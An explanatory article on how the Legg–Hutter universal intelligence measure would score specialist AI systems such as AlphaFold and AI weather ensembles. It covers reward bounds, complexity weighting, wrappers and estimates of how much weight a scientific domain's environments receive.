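# How Universal Intelligence Measures Score Superhuman Specialist AI Systems

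## What does the Legg–Hutter measure compute?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of machine intelligence that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed in the mid-2000s. It gives any agent, such as a chess program, a robot or a person, a single score between 0 and 1, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon). Roughly, the score is a weighted sum of the agent's expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight.

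Many AI systems do one thing extremely well and nothing else. Examples include AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the best machine-learning weather models. The Legg–Hutter definition also covers these specialists. Their scores depend on details of the formula that are easy to overlook, such as what counts as a reward or how fast the weights fall as environments get more complex.

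### From a sentence to a game

Legg and Hutter (2006) published a short first version of the idea in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* and the full account a year later in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). In the later paper, they collected ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and looked for common features. In nearly all of the definitions, an individual faces an outside situation and does well or badly in it. The individual doesn't know the situation fully in advance, so learning and adapting matter. Legg and Hutter summarized this in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

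That sentence makes breadth part of the definition rather than a consequence of the mathematics. It also makes intelligence depend only on results, so Legg and Hutter accept that an absurdly large look-up table of good answers would be as intelligent as a clever algorithm if it did equally well.

To make the sentence precise, Legg and Hutter use a standard setup from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. Their example is the Two Coins Game. Two 50-cent coins are tossed in each round, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The game then repeats with two new coins.

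The player is the *agent*, and the *environment* is whatever produces the coins, tosses them and pays out. The agent's guess is its *action*. The environment then returns an *observation* (how the coins landed) and a *reward* ($0 or $1). The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next action from the history so far. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess 1 in every round. If each coin instead lands heads three times in four, two heads come up in 9 rounds out of 16 and one head in 6 out of 16. An agent that keeps count of the heads will eventually switch its guess to 2, while an agent with the fixed policy "always guess 1" will keep winning less often.

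Legg and Hutter give the agent rewards rather than instructions because instructions require language, and they want a definition that also covers agents without any. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog, for example, but can teach it with treats. The agent therefore has to work out its task from the rewards. The environment defines that task, so if the two-coin game rewarded wrong guesses instead, it would be a different environment with a different best policy.

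In the formal version, the agent and environment take turns sending each other symbols from finite sets. The agent, written π, is any function that takes the history so far and returns probabilities for the next action. The environment, written μ, does the same for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't restrict how π works internally, so π could be a learning algorithm, a program that prints the digits of a fixed number regardless of its input, or a human pressing buttons.

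### Why total reward has a ceiling

The measure also needs a number for how well an agent does in one environment. Total reward is hard to use for this when the rounds never end. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000 rounds they are about 900 and 936, and the explorer's lead keeps growing. Which agent is better depends on how much one cares about the distant future, and over an infinite future both totals are infinite.

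The textbook remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward *i* rounds away by γ^i for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is 100 rounds away counts as just over 0.004, and the agent in effect plans about 20 rounds ahead. But whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. Worse, γ is a free parameter, so each value would give a different definition of intelligence.

Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, written V(μ,π), therefore always lies between 0 and 1.

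As Legg and Hutter describe it, the Two Coins Game breaks this rule, since a lucky player could collect a dollar a round forever. The game satisfies the rule if a correct guess pays 1/2 in round one, 1/4 in round two, 1/8 in round three and so on, so that a perfect run totals 1. With fair coins, always guessing one head then has a V of 1/2, guessing at random has 1/3, and always guessing two heads has 1/4. In this version, 99.9% of the money is in the first ten rounds, so an agent that needs ten rounds to catch on has little left to win. Other environments give their biggest rewards late. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) points out that since the sum includes every environment with bounded rewards, it also includes every possible preference between sooner and later rewards.

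Legg and Hutter answer the objection that the real world has no such ceiling by arguing that the universe contains no rewards until something interprets its states as good or bad for an agent. Strictly, they say, a separate goal system should do the interpreting, and the ceiling would belong to that system, but they include the system in the environment for convenience.

### Which environments, and why not equally?

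The informal definition covers a wide range of environments, and Legg and Hutter take the widest range they think workable. They can't include every conceivable probability rule, because most of these have no finite description, so no computer could run them as a test. They therefore include only computable environments, which some program can simulate. These environments can still involve chance, because the program only has to give the probability of each outcome. For example, a very short program can state that heads has probability one half, even though no program can predict real coin tosses.

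The Legg–Hutter measure can't weight all computable environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them. If they all had the same positive weight, however tiny, the weights would add up to infinity, and if they all had zero weight, every agent would score zero. Some environments must therefore count for more than others. This argument doesn't establish which ones, so Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

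Legg and Hutter take an example from IQ tests. A question shows the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number. People answer 10, using the rule 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its fifth value is 58. This formula is 2k plus 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), a term that equals zero at the first four positions. Changing the 2 in front of that term can produce any fifth number. Both 10 and 58 are therefore consistent with the four numbers shown. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and that is the answer scored as correct. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor is part of what we mean by intelligent behaviour.

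An agent that favors simple explanations will sometimes do badly, as another of their examples shows. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" You get each note only if you say yes. By the 13th note any sensible person is saying yes every time, and at the 13th yes the stranger pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent person who hadn't spotted the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still consider the sensible person's behavior more intelligent. They think a measure of intelligence needs to reward good use of Occam's razor *on average*, which it will do if it gives simple environments more weight.

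This last step moves from a claim about how agents should reason to a claim about how to score them, and one can accept the first claim without the second. *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, a 2019 paper on alternative ways to compare agents, treats the resulting extra weight on simple environments as a defect of the measure.

Simplicity here means the simplicity of the environment, not how easy it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment, with many links between actions and observations, that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Every policy in it is optimal, including doing nothing. The rules of Go, by contrast, fit on a page, but humans took centuries to learn to play it well. A problem is difficult, in this sense, when its simplest good *solution* is complex.

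Legg and Hutter weight each environment by its complexity because Occam's razor concerns which model of the world is likely to be true, not whether the model's details matter for earning reward. Legg grants that weighting by the complexity of the simplest good solution "may have some merit", but he keeps to the stricter reading of the razor.

### Measuring complexity in bits

Legg and Hutter's formula measures complexity using Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, however long that program takes to run. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times in a loop. A long string of random bits almost always has a high K because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits, so there aren't enough short programs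 to produce them all.

Program length depends on the programming language, so K is measured on an agreed universal computer, or language, called the *reference machine*. Switching reference machines increases the K of any object by at most the length, in bits, of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. This length is the same for every object, but it can be large enough to change which of two agents scores higher.

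Legg and Hutter apply K to environments by numbering them. A mechanical procedure can list all the computable environments, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that prints μ's position in the list. A larger number doesn't necessarily need a longer program. Legg gives the example of 2^1000, which is far larger than a number made of 100 random bits but contains less information, because it takes only a few symbols to describe.

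Each environment then gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. If you wrote a program by flipping a coin for each bit, the chance of producing one particular program of K bits would be 2^(−K). Legg and Hutter also require that no valid program be the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights sum to at most 1.

The whole definition now fits on one line:

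**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)**

The measure sums the agent's expected total reward, multiplied by the environment's weight, over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. No agent scores exactly 0 or exactly 1 because, as Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, one computable environment always gives full reward, another never gives any, and no policy can change either.

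### A sum with three environments

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and an agent got middling results in the two simpler ones and a poor result in the most complex one.

| Complexity of environment | Weight | Agent's expected reward | Contribution to Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.0750 |
| 5 bits | 0.031 | 0.5 | 0.0156 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |

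The agent's score is about 0.0908. If its engineers improve it until it plays the 10-bit environment perfectly, with an expected reward of 1, that environment's contribution rises to its maximum of 0.00098, and the total rises to 0.0916. Raising the agent's reward in the 3-bit environment from 0.6 to about 0.606 would increase the total by the same amount.

Seven bits separate the simplest of these environments from the most complex, a factor of 128 in weight. A gap of 100 bits would make the factor about 10^30. (The absolute numbers in the table are unrealistically small. A C program that does nothing but print 1s forever, which Legg uses as an example of near-minimal code, has 28 characters, or 224 bits. But adding the same number of bits to every environment shrinks all scores by the same factor and leaves the comparison between agents as it was.)

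*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) states that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those at 100 or below. The figure of 100 is best read as an illustration. Because the weights have a finite total, environments above some complexity must hardly affect the score, but that cut-off depends on the reference machine. There are also many more complex environments than simple ones, just as there are 1,024 bit strings of length 10 but only 8 of length 3, so a large family of complex environments can weigh much more than any single member. The toy sum bounds only how much an agent can score from a single environment, and a scientific domain may well contain many.

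### The top of the scale

AIXI, an agent Hutter defined before the measure existed, attains the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it might be, and gives simpler environments higher probability by the same 2^(−K) rule. After each round, it updates these probabilities based on what it has seen, then picks the action with the highest expected future reward across the remaining hypotheses. Υ is exactly the expected reward under AIXI's starting probabilities, so no agent can score higher than AIXI, provided that AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states this condition explicitly.

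Legg and Hutter say they derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence for the measure. AIXI leads only in the weighted total, and a specialist may well do better in the environment it was built for.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute what it does, but computable agents can get as close to its score as one likes. Leike and Hutter prove this with a look-up table that stores AIXI's moves for enough rounds that the reward remaining afterwards is too small to matter.

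Nobody can compute Υ either. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) attributes this to the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. To confirm an object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, one would have to check every program shorter than the best one found, and some of those will still be running, with no way to tell whether they will produce the object or run forever. Finding a shorter program that produces the object lowers the estimate of K, but no general method can confirm that a program is the shortest.

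Legg and Hutter don't think this invalidates their definition. They compare it to the definition of randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any regularity, although a practical test can only look for some regularities. A definition can be right even if tests only approximate it. But nobody can use the formula to calculate the score of a specialist such as AlphaFold, so claims about its score have to rest on bounds and comparisons with other agents, or on tests that sample a finite number of environments.

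Researchers still use the measure as a reference point. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-authored, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it to ground their discussion of human-level AI and superintelligence, though they say their use of the score is "not literal". They do not count AlphaFold as a superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain. They base this on their verbal definition of superintelligence and do not calculate AlphaFold's score.

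## How can a protein structure or weather model be scored as an agent?

The Legg–Hutter measure can score AlphaFold and AI weather models, although they don't look like agents. They play no games, collect no rewards, and do nothing until someone gives them data. But Legg and Hutter require only that an agent respond to every possible history with an action, or with probabilities for actions. Turning a predictor into such an agent takes several decisions, some of which change the score without changing the predictor.

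### How accurate are the protein models?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape. Structure prediction means working out that shape from the order of the amino acids. The main test is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. Its organizers find proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured or are about to measure, and release only the sequences. Teams submit predictions before the measured structures become public, and independent assessors then compare the two. The 2024 round, CASP16, had 101 targets and drew more than 128,000 submissions from 110 research groups.

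The usual score for a single protein, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a meter, about the size of an atom. AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14 in 2020. The median score in that round, taking the best prediction for each target, was above 90. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) attribute this to AlphaFold 2 in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, and consider structure prediction largely solved for single protein chains since then.

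Scores have barely risen since. The best predictions hardly improved between 2022 and 2024, even with the arrival of AlphaFold 3. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions now agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. The *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found no target whose overall fold the field as a whole got wrong. The top single entrant by GDT_TS was Yang-Server, an automated system that combines AlphaFold with a more thorough search for related sequences, and AlphaFold 3 alone scored slightly lower.

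The CASP17 results came out on November 30, 2026. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes (for example, an antibody bound to its target), according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The report gives rankings but no accuracy figures. This matters for immune complexes because a team can win a category in which every team does badly, and CASP (2026) had listed these complexes beforehand as a major failure area for deep learning.

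In 2024, deep learning was no better than older methods at predicting the shape of RNA, a different kind of molecule. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* also advises caution with novel proteins that have no detectable relatives among the known structures. "Superhuman at protein structure" therefore applies to a large part of the field, but not all of it.

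### How accurate are the weather models?

The standard baseline for AI weather models is the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF runs a simulation of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points, and the spread of the results gives probabilities. Researchers usually grade such forecasts by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the forecast probabilities are from what happened. A lower score is better, and for a single definite forecast the CRPS is the size of the error.

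Google DeepMind introduced its AI ensemble model, GenCast, in December 2024. According to figures in *U-Cast* (2026), which presents a later rival, GenCast's CRPS for east–west wind near the ground is 18% lower than the physics ensemble's at one day ahead, 13% lower at three days and 4% lower at ten. For the pressure pattern about five kilometers up, the reductions are 10%, 7% and 3%.

On July 1, 2025, ECMWF (2025) put its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, which produces 51 forecasts at a time, into operation alongside the physics model. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports that the AI ensemble beats the physics ensemble on most medium-range scores and runs in under a minute on a single graphics processor. The improvements reach 25%, but ECMWF found that temperature forecasts got worse high in the atmosphere, at the 100 hPa pressure level.

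*Sonny-ENS* (November 2026) describes a research model that beats the physics ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of weather variable and forecast length. On the main targets, its CRPS averages 8.3% lower (better) than the ensemble's. Another research model, Google DeepMind's FGN, was trained with far more computing power and has a CRPS 6.3% lower still.

### Superhuman compared with whom?

A chess program is superhuman if it beats the best human players. Protein prediction once had a similar contest. For much of CASP's history, entries with human input did better than fully automatic ones, but in 2024 an automatic server ranked first. AlphaFold, however, became famous for how it compared with laboratory experiments, and "superhuman" fits that comparison less well. CASP treats the measured structure as the correct answer, so no prediction can score better than the experiment. A prediction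 that was closer to the true shape than the measurement would lose points. For three CASP16 targets, an assessor did use the predictions to suggest improvements to the experimental structures. AlphaFold can roughly match an experiment without anyone having to perform it.

Weather is different because the AI model and the physics simulation both forecast something that hasn't happened yet, so either can be more accurate. The result still depends on the data used to check the forecasts and on the system the AI is compared with. ECMWF found that its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, can look worse than the physics ensemble in the first days of a forecast when both are checked against the physics system's own reconstruction of the weather, but not when they are checked against readings from weather stations and balloons. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026),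 a study of record-breaking heat, two AI ensembles beat the raw physics ensemble at every forecast length, but their lead over statistically corrected physics forecasts was smaller.

None of these comparisons enters the Legg–Hutter formula, which counts the reward an agent earns and takes no account of what a rival would have earned. Suppose an environment pays 1 for a CRPS of zero and nothing for a CRPS of 500 or more, with a straight line in between. On ten-day forecasts of the pressure pattern, GenCast has a CRPS of 254 and the physics ensemble has 262. GenCast would then earn 0.492 and the physics ensemble 0.476. Being "superhuman" is worth 0.016 here, before the environment's weight shrinks it further. (The cut-off of 500 is made up, but any payment rule has to fix something like it.)

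### Turning a predictor into a policy

A protein test fits Legg and Hutter's symbol-by-symbol format with a little work. Imagine an environment with 100 proteins:

1. The environment sends the first protein's sequence, one amino acid per round, followed by an end marker. The agent has to reply to every letter, so it sends a filler symbol, which the environment ignores.
2. The agent runs its model and spells out the predicted structure in digits. GDT_TS uses only one atom per amino acid, so a protein with 300 amino acids needs 900 coordinates. At four digits each, to the nearest tenth of an ångström, that takes 3,600 rounds. The rounding shifts each coordinate by at most 0.05 Å, which is small compared with the 1 Å threshold.
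3. After the last digit, the environment calculates the GDT_TS and pays a reward of GDT_TS/100, divided by 100 because there are 100 proteins. It then starts on the next sequence.

The total reward can't exceed 1, as the definition requires. V is the average GDT_TS divided by 100, so a model that averages 90 has a V of 0.9 in this environment. To grade predictions, the environment's program must contain the correct structures or be able to compute them, which affects the environment's complexity and therefore its weight.

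A weather environment works the same way, with much longer messages. According to ECMWF's model card, *aifs ens 2.0*, the current AIFS ENS divides the atmosphere into cells about 31 kilometers across, at 14 levels. With about 530,000 cells per level and five quantities in each cell, one map of the atmosphere has about 37 million numbers. A 15-day forecast in six-hour steps, run 51 times, has more than 100 billion. Exchanging these numbers one digit at a time would be impractical, but the definition doesn't penalize the number of rounds or the computing time.

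The agent has to send all 51 forecasts to get credit for the underlying probabilities. Legg and Hutter allow random policies, so an agent could pick one of the 51 at random, but the environment receives only the symbols sent and would grade that single forecast as if the agent were certain of it.

The choice of accuracy score can also change which forecaster ranks higher. *Beyond the record* (2026) compares AI ensembles with the physics ensemble on record-breaking weather. For wind forecasts two days ahead, the AI model ArchesWeatherGen has a 19.5% higher (worse) CRPS than the physics ensemble across all cases, but it does 18.9% better on a version of the score that counts only record winds. Since the reward is part of the environment, using each score as the reward creates a different environment, and the ranking of the two forecasters reverses between them.

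In both the protein and weather environments, the agent's actions affect nothing except its reward. A forecast doesn't change the weather, just as a guess in the Two Coins Game doesn't change how the coins land. Many other computable environments, such as a maze or a game against an opponent, respond to the agent's actions. A predictor has no mechanism for handling those responses because its designers never needed one.

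### What happens when the input isn't a protein?

AlphaFold's neural network needs a separate piece of code, the *wrapper*, to exchange symbols with the environment. The wrapper reads one letter per round, sending filler symbols until it receives the end marker. It then passes the full sequence to the network, converts the output to digits and sends them one by one. The measure scores the complete rule from histories to actions, so the wrapper is part of the agent.

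In the protein environment, the wrapper is routine code. But universal intelligence sums over every computable environment, and in most of them the inputs have nothing to do with proteins. A policy must specify an action for every possible history, including those for which AlphaFold provides no answer, so someone has to decide what the wrapper does by default.

The sum is easiest to define if all environments use the same symbols, say 0 and 1. Five bits give 32 codes, enough for 20 amino acids and an end marker, with 11 left over. If an environment sends random bits, the wrapper will hit an unused code after about three codes on average, and can then treat the input as something other than a protein. A very simple environment can be harder to recognize as a non-protein. If one sends only zeros, and 00000 is the code for the amino acid alanine, the wrapper would read the input as an endless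 protein made of alanine and wait forever for the end marker, sending filler the whole time.

If the wrapper does detect that its input isn't a protein, it could send a fixed symbol or a random one. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, a default of "one head" earns twice as much as a default of "two heads", although both agents contain the same AlphaFold and would do equally well on proteins. With the biased coins, "two heads" earns more.

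A programmer could also cheat by having the wrapper pass all unfamiliar input to a small learning program that counts heads and adjusts its guesses. The combined agent would do well at both coins and proteins, and the definition allows this, but AlphaFold would have contributed nothing to the success at coins. For the score to be informative about AlphaFold, the wrapper has to be as simple as possible, with a default that doesn't learn. This requirement is a convention about fair testing and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

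Legg and Hutter skip this step in their example of a specialist, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. They write that its value will be low in every environment other than chess, since it only plays chess. But Deep Blue on its own can't respond to a coin toss at all, so its score in the Two Coins Game depends on a default response that they don't specify.

The wrapper also ties the model to one input format. Sending the same proteins in a different code would create a separate environment, and AlphaFold with the original wrapper would do badly in it. Weather models similarly depend on prepared input. AIFS ENS starts from a complete map of the atmosphere, which ECMWF produces by combining satellite, aircraft and station readings with a short physics-based forecast. AIFS ENS would have no usable input in an environment that sent only the raw readings. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026)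 describes a different AI system, AI-DOP, that forecasts directly from the readings.

### Is the agent the model, the training or the team?

So far "AlphaFold" has meant a *frozen model*, one whose parameters no longer change. The current AIFS ENS is also frozen. ECMWF trained it for 300,000 steps on weather from 1979 to 2022, then for another 7,900 steps on operational data from 2018 to 2024. If today's forecast turns out badly, the model will still make tomorrow's with the same parameters.

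This can cause trouble when the input changes. In 2026 ECMWF upgraded its physics system, which also altered the maps that AIFS ENS starts from. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that when the old and new versions of AIFS ENS both started from the new maps, the version trained on prototype data from the new system did better. The frozen model couldn't adjust itself, so ECMWF's staff had to restart the training.

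One could therefore count the model with its training procedure still running as the agent. Genewein and colleagues argue for something like this when the comparison is with AIXI. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, they argue that its proper counterpart is an architecture together with a training algorithm, judged by the reward it accumulates over its whole lifetime, and that a trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has already received the same training data. They make the point about large language models, but it applies equally to AlphaFold, which would otherwise have the advantage of training on thousands of known protein structures that AIXI had not seen.

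Their remark is about which comparisons are fair, and a frozen model can still have a universal intelligence score. The extra data wouldn't raise AIXI's score, which is already the maximum. Knowing about proteins in advance helps in protein environments, but in others it can only waste time or mislead.

Leaving the training switched on also has limited effect. AlphaFold's training compares each predicted structure with the correct one and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. In the 100-protein environment, the agent receives only a single number for how good its answer was, never the correct structure, so the existing procedure can't learn there without a redesign. Continued training suits weather models better, because the next day's map shows what the forecast should have been. In the Two Coins Game, though, a weather model's training procedure could at best learn how often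 heads comes up, and someone would still have to add a rule for turning that frequency into a guess.

The score also depends on whether the agent starts out trained. An untrained copy of AIFS ENS would need many thousands of steps before it forecast anything useful. If the environment halves the reward after every forecast, almost all of the total is available in the first ten. The frozen model would collect a good share of it and the untrained learner almost none, although the learner might do better in an environment where rewards come later.

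The remaining candidate is *the research team with its whole pipeline*. CASP ranks teams and their systems, which are often more than a single model. The Tianjin winners' system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side, then selects among the structures they produce. This selection can matter as much as the model. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* compares AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 on 12 proteins from CASP16. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top-ranked predictions averaged 0.825 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.838 for AlphaFold 3. The best of each protein's top five AlphaFold 3 predictions averaged 0.870, so picking the right structure each time would have raised the average more than moving from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3 did.

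Databases are part of the pipeline as well. AlphaFold usually works from a collection of related sequences, and someone has to supply the database and the search program. The same issue arises for general-purpose AI. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but much worse without it. An agent's score on protein prediction can therefore depend on whether the database counts as part of the agent.

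A small change to the 100-protein environment shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose the environment sends every sequence backwards after the 50th protein. The frozen AlphaFold would keep predicting shapes for the wrong sequences. If its GDT_TS fell from 90 to 20, its V would be 0.55. A version whose training procedure was redesigned to learn from rewards would have only 50 more proteins to learn from, probably far too few. A human team would see its rewards collapse and look at the data. Natural proteins usually begin with the amino acid methionine, so a biologist might well notice that the new sequences tend to end with it. If the team scored poorly on only two proteins before reversing the input, its V would be about 0.89.

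The team's extra 0.34 measures human adaptability and provides little information about AlphaFold. Legg and Hutter similarly point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless without "significant human intervention". People who call AlphaFold narrow usually mean the frozen model without such intervention. That model has no input for rewards, so rewards can't change what it does next.

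## How much weight does one scientific domain receive?

Frozen AlphaFold has an expected reward of 0.9 in the 100-protein environment, so that environment adds 0.9 × 2^(−K) to AlphaFold's universal intelligence, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. Legg and Hutter consider the same product for Deep Blue and chess. They call the weight of chess small but don't give a number.

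Nobody can calculate K exactly, but any working program for an environment sets an upper limit on K and therefore a lower limit on the weight.

### Storing the answers

The most direct program for the 100-protein environment contains a list of the sequences and their measured structures. Each amino acid is one of 20 kinds and takes about 4.3 bits to specify, so the sequences take about 130,000 bits if each protein has 300 amino acids.

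The structures take more. Four-digit coordinates would need about 1.2 million bits, but the program can use fewer because the atoms GDT_TS compares, one per amino acid, are almost always about 3.8 Å from their neighbors in the chain. Once the program has placed one atom, the next must lie on a sphere of that radius. Dividing the sphere into patches 0.1 Å wide gives about 18,000 positions, and choosing one takes about 14 bits. The total is 420,000 bits for all the structures and 550,000 for the whole list.

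A weather test needs far more storage. Each forecast requires a starting map and a map of what happened next. One map for AIFS ENS has about 37 million numbers, so at ten bits per number, 100 forecasts take about 74 billion bits. Good compression might remove most of that, but billions of bits would probably remain.

The protein test becomes much shorter if it uses only one small protein. A chain of 50 amino acids needs about 900 bits of data. The program also has to send the sequence, read the agent's digits and grade them, which might take 400 characters of C, or 3,200 bits, bringing the total to about 4,100 bits. AIFS ENS has no comparably small test on real weather, because it can't start without a complete map.

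### Replacing the answers with physics

A program doesn't have to store structures if it can compute them from physical law. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, guessed the length of a program for the known laws. He combined gravity with the standard model of particle physics, which covers everything else. The equations fit on one line, and with the 20 or so constants that physicists have to measure, they fill about a page. Defining the symbols takes another page, as does the underlying mathematics of numbers and sets. Hutter estimated that a C program simulating the universe would need around ten pages, or 20,000 characters (160,000 bits). He conjectured that the shortest program might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits.

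Hutter calls these figures a quick rule-of-thumb guess. He also warns that the axioms are probably inconsistent and that it isn't obvious how to turn them into a working simulation. For protein folding, though, his figure may well be too high, since folding doesn't depend on gravity or on the forces inside atomic nuclei. The program would have to include the chemical formulas of the amino acids, but all 20 take only about 330 characters, or 2,600 bits, in chemists' line notation.

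Such a program would be absurdly slow. It would follow every electron in the protein and the surrounding water, which no computer could do in practice. This makes no difference to K, which ignores running time. Hutter judges physical theories the same way. He calls quantum electrodynamics, the theory behind all of chemistry, "computationally a nightmare" and doesn't hold that against it. (Legg and Hutter mention alternatives to K that do charge for running time.)

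The program also has to supply proteins to fold. Generating random ones adds almost nothing to K, because the program only has to state that each amino acid has a probability of 1/20. But most random chains don't settle into one stable shape. The program could simulate each chain and keep only those that do. This would take a few more lines of code and an enormous amount of time, but again the time doesn't increase K. AlphaFold might do badly on the remaining chains, because a random chain has no related sequences in any database.

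The physics of weather is simpler, since air on a rotating planet follows a handful of fluid equations. If a model of a smooth, dry planet, warmed most at the equator, takes five pages of code, it is 80,000 bits long at Hutter's 2,000 characters per page.

### What does it cost to pick out Earth?

AlphaFold learned from Earth's proteins and AIFS ENS from Earth's weather, and both reflect a particular history. Listing 100 natural protein sequences adds 130,000 bits to the physics program, bringing it to about 290,000 bits. If the simulated structures differ from the measured ones, the program also needs a table of corrections, as Hutter adds for theories that get some observations wrong.

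In a universe where the laws and starting conditions determined everything, the program could find Earth's proteins by simulating the whole universe and looking in the right place. Hutter calculates that specifying the place takes few bits. If one numbers all the stars that have ever existed by date of birth, the Sun's number takes about 75 bits, and picking Earth from the eight planets takes 3 more. Earth's proteins and mountains would all follow from the physics program and this short address.

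But quantum events appear to be random, and Hutter includes random noise in what a complete theory must specify. A simulation that drew its own random outcomes would produce a different planet at the same address on every run. To get Earth's proteins, the program would have to record the random outcomes that shaped their evolution, or list the protein sequences directly. The estimate for natural proteins therefore depends partly on whether quantum randomness is real, which physicists haven't settled.

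For weather, the program has to store Earth's terrain. The AIFS ENS grid has about 530,000 cells, roughly 160,000 of them on land. Storing the height of each land cell in eight bits takes about 1.3 million bits, or somewhat less with compression.

The starting state can add almost nothing to the program's length, even though it contains 37 million numbers. The typical behavior of a simulated atmosphere gradually stops depending on how it started, so the program can begin with still air, run for a simulated year and then start the test. The resulting weather never occurred, but forecasting it is much the same problem. If the test has to use the real weather of a particular month, the program must store the maps, because small errors in a starting map grow until, after a few weeks, the simulation no longer resembles what happened.

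| Environment | Rough program length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 natural proteins, stored structures | 550,000 bits | 10^(−166,000) |
| 100 natural proteins, simulated structures | 290,000 bits | 10^(−87,000) |
| Random chains that fold, simulated structures | 160,000 bits | 10^(−48,000) |
| One natural protein of 50 amino acids, stored structure | 4,100 bits | 10^(−1,200) |
| 100 real weather forecasts, stored maps | 74 billion bits | 10^(−22 billion) |
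| Simulated weather with Earth's terrain | 1.4 million bits | 10^(−420,000) |
| Simulated weather on a smooth planet | 80,000 bits | 10^(−24,000) |

These lengths count code as plain text, so the code could shrink to a tenth of its length if Hutter's guess about compression is right. The lists of sequences would shrink much less. There are far fewer short programs than possible lists, so only about one list in a thousand could be ten bits shorter than its plain form. This argument does not apply to the laws of physics, and nobody can rule out that a very short program produces them.

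Simplicity weighting gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, so it favors deep laws over long lists of facts. But a single small fact has a shorter description than either. Among protein environments, the smallest table of facts therefore receives the most weight, more than the physics.

### A ceiling for the whole domain

Because the expected reward V never exceeds 1, an environment's weight is also the most that any agent can score from it. A perfect protein predictor can therefore score at most about 10^(−301) from a 1,000-bit environment. Even at 100 bits, the maximum would be 8 × 10^(−31). All environments share some of these bits as overhead, but the one-protein test is still almost 3,900 bits longer than the 224-bit C program that prints 1s forever.

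But a domain contains many environments, and their weights add up. There are 2^130,000 possible lists of 100 proteins of this length, so together they might seem to outweigh the simple environments.

In *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975), Chaitin considered objects that come in pairs, such as a set of physical laws and a list of proteins. He proved that the weights of all pairs with the same first part add up to about the weight of that part alone, within a fixed factor. The total can't be much larger because any program that produces a pair becomes a program for its first part when one adds a fixed-length instruction to discard the second.

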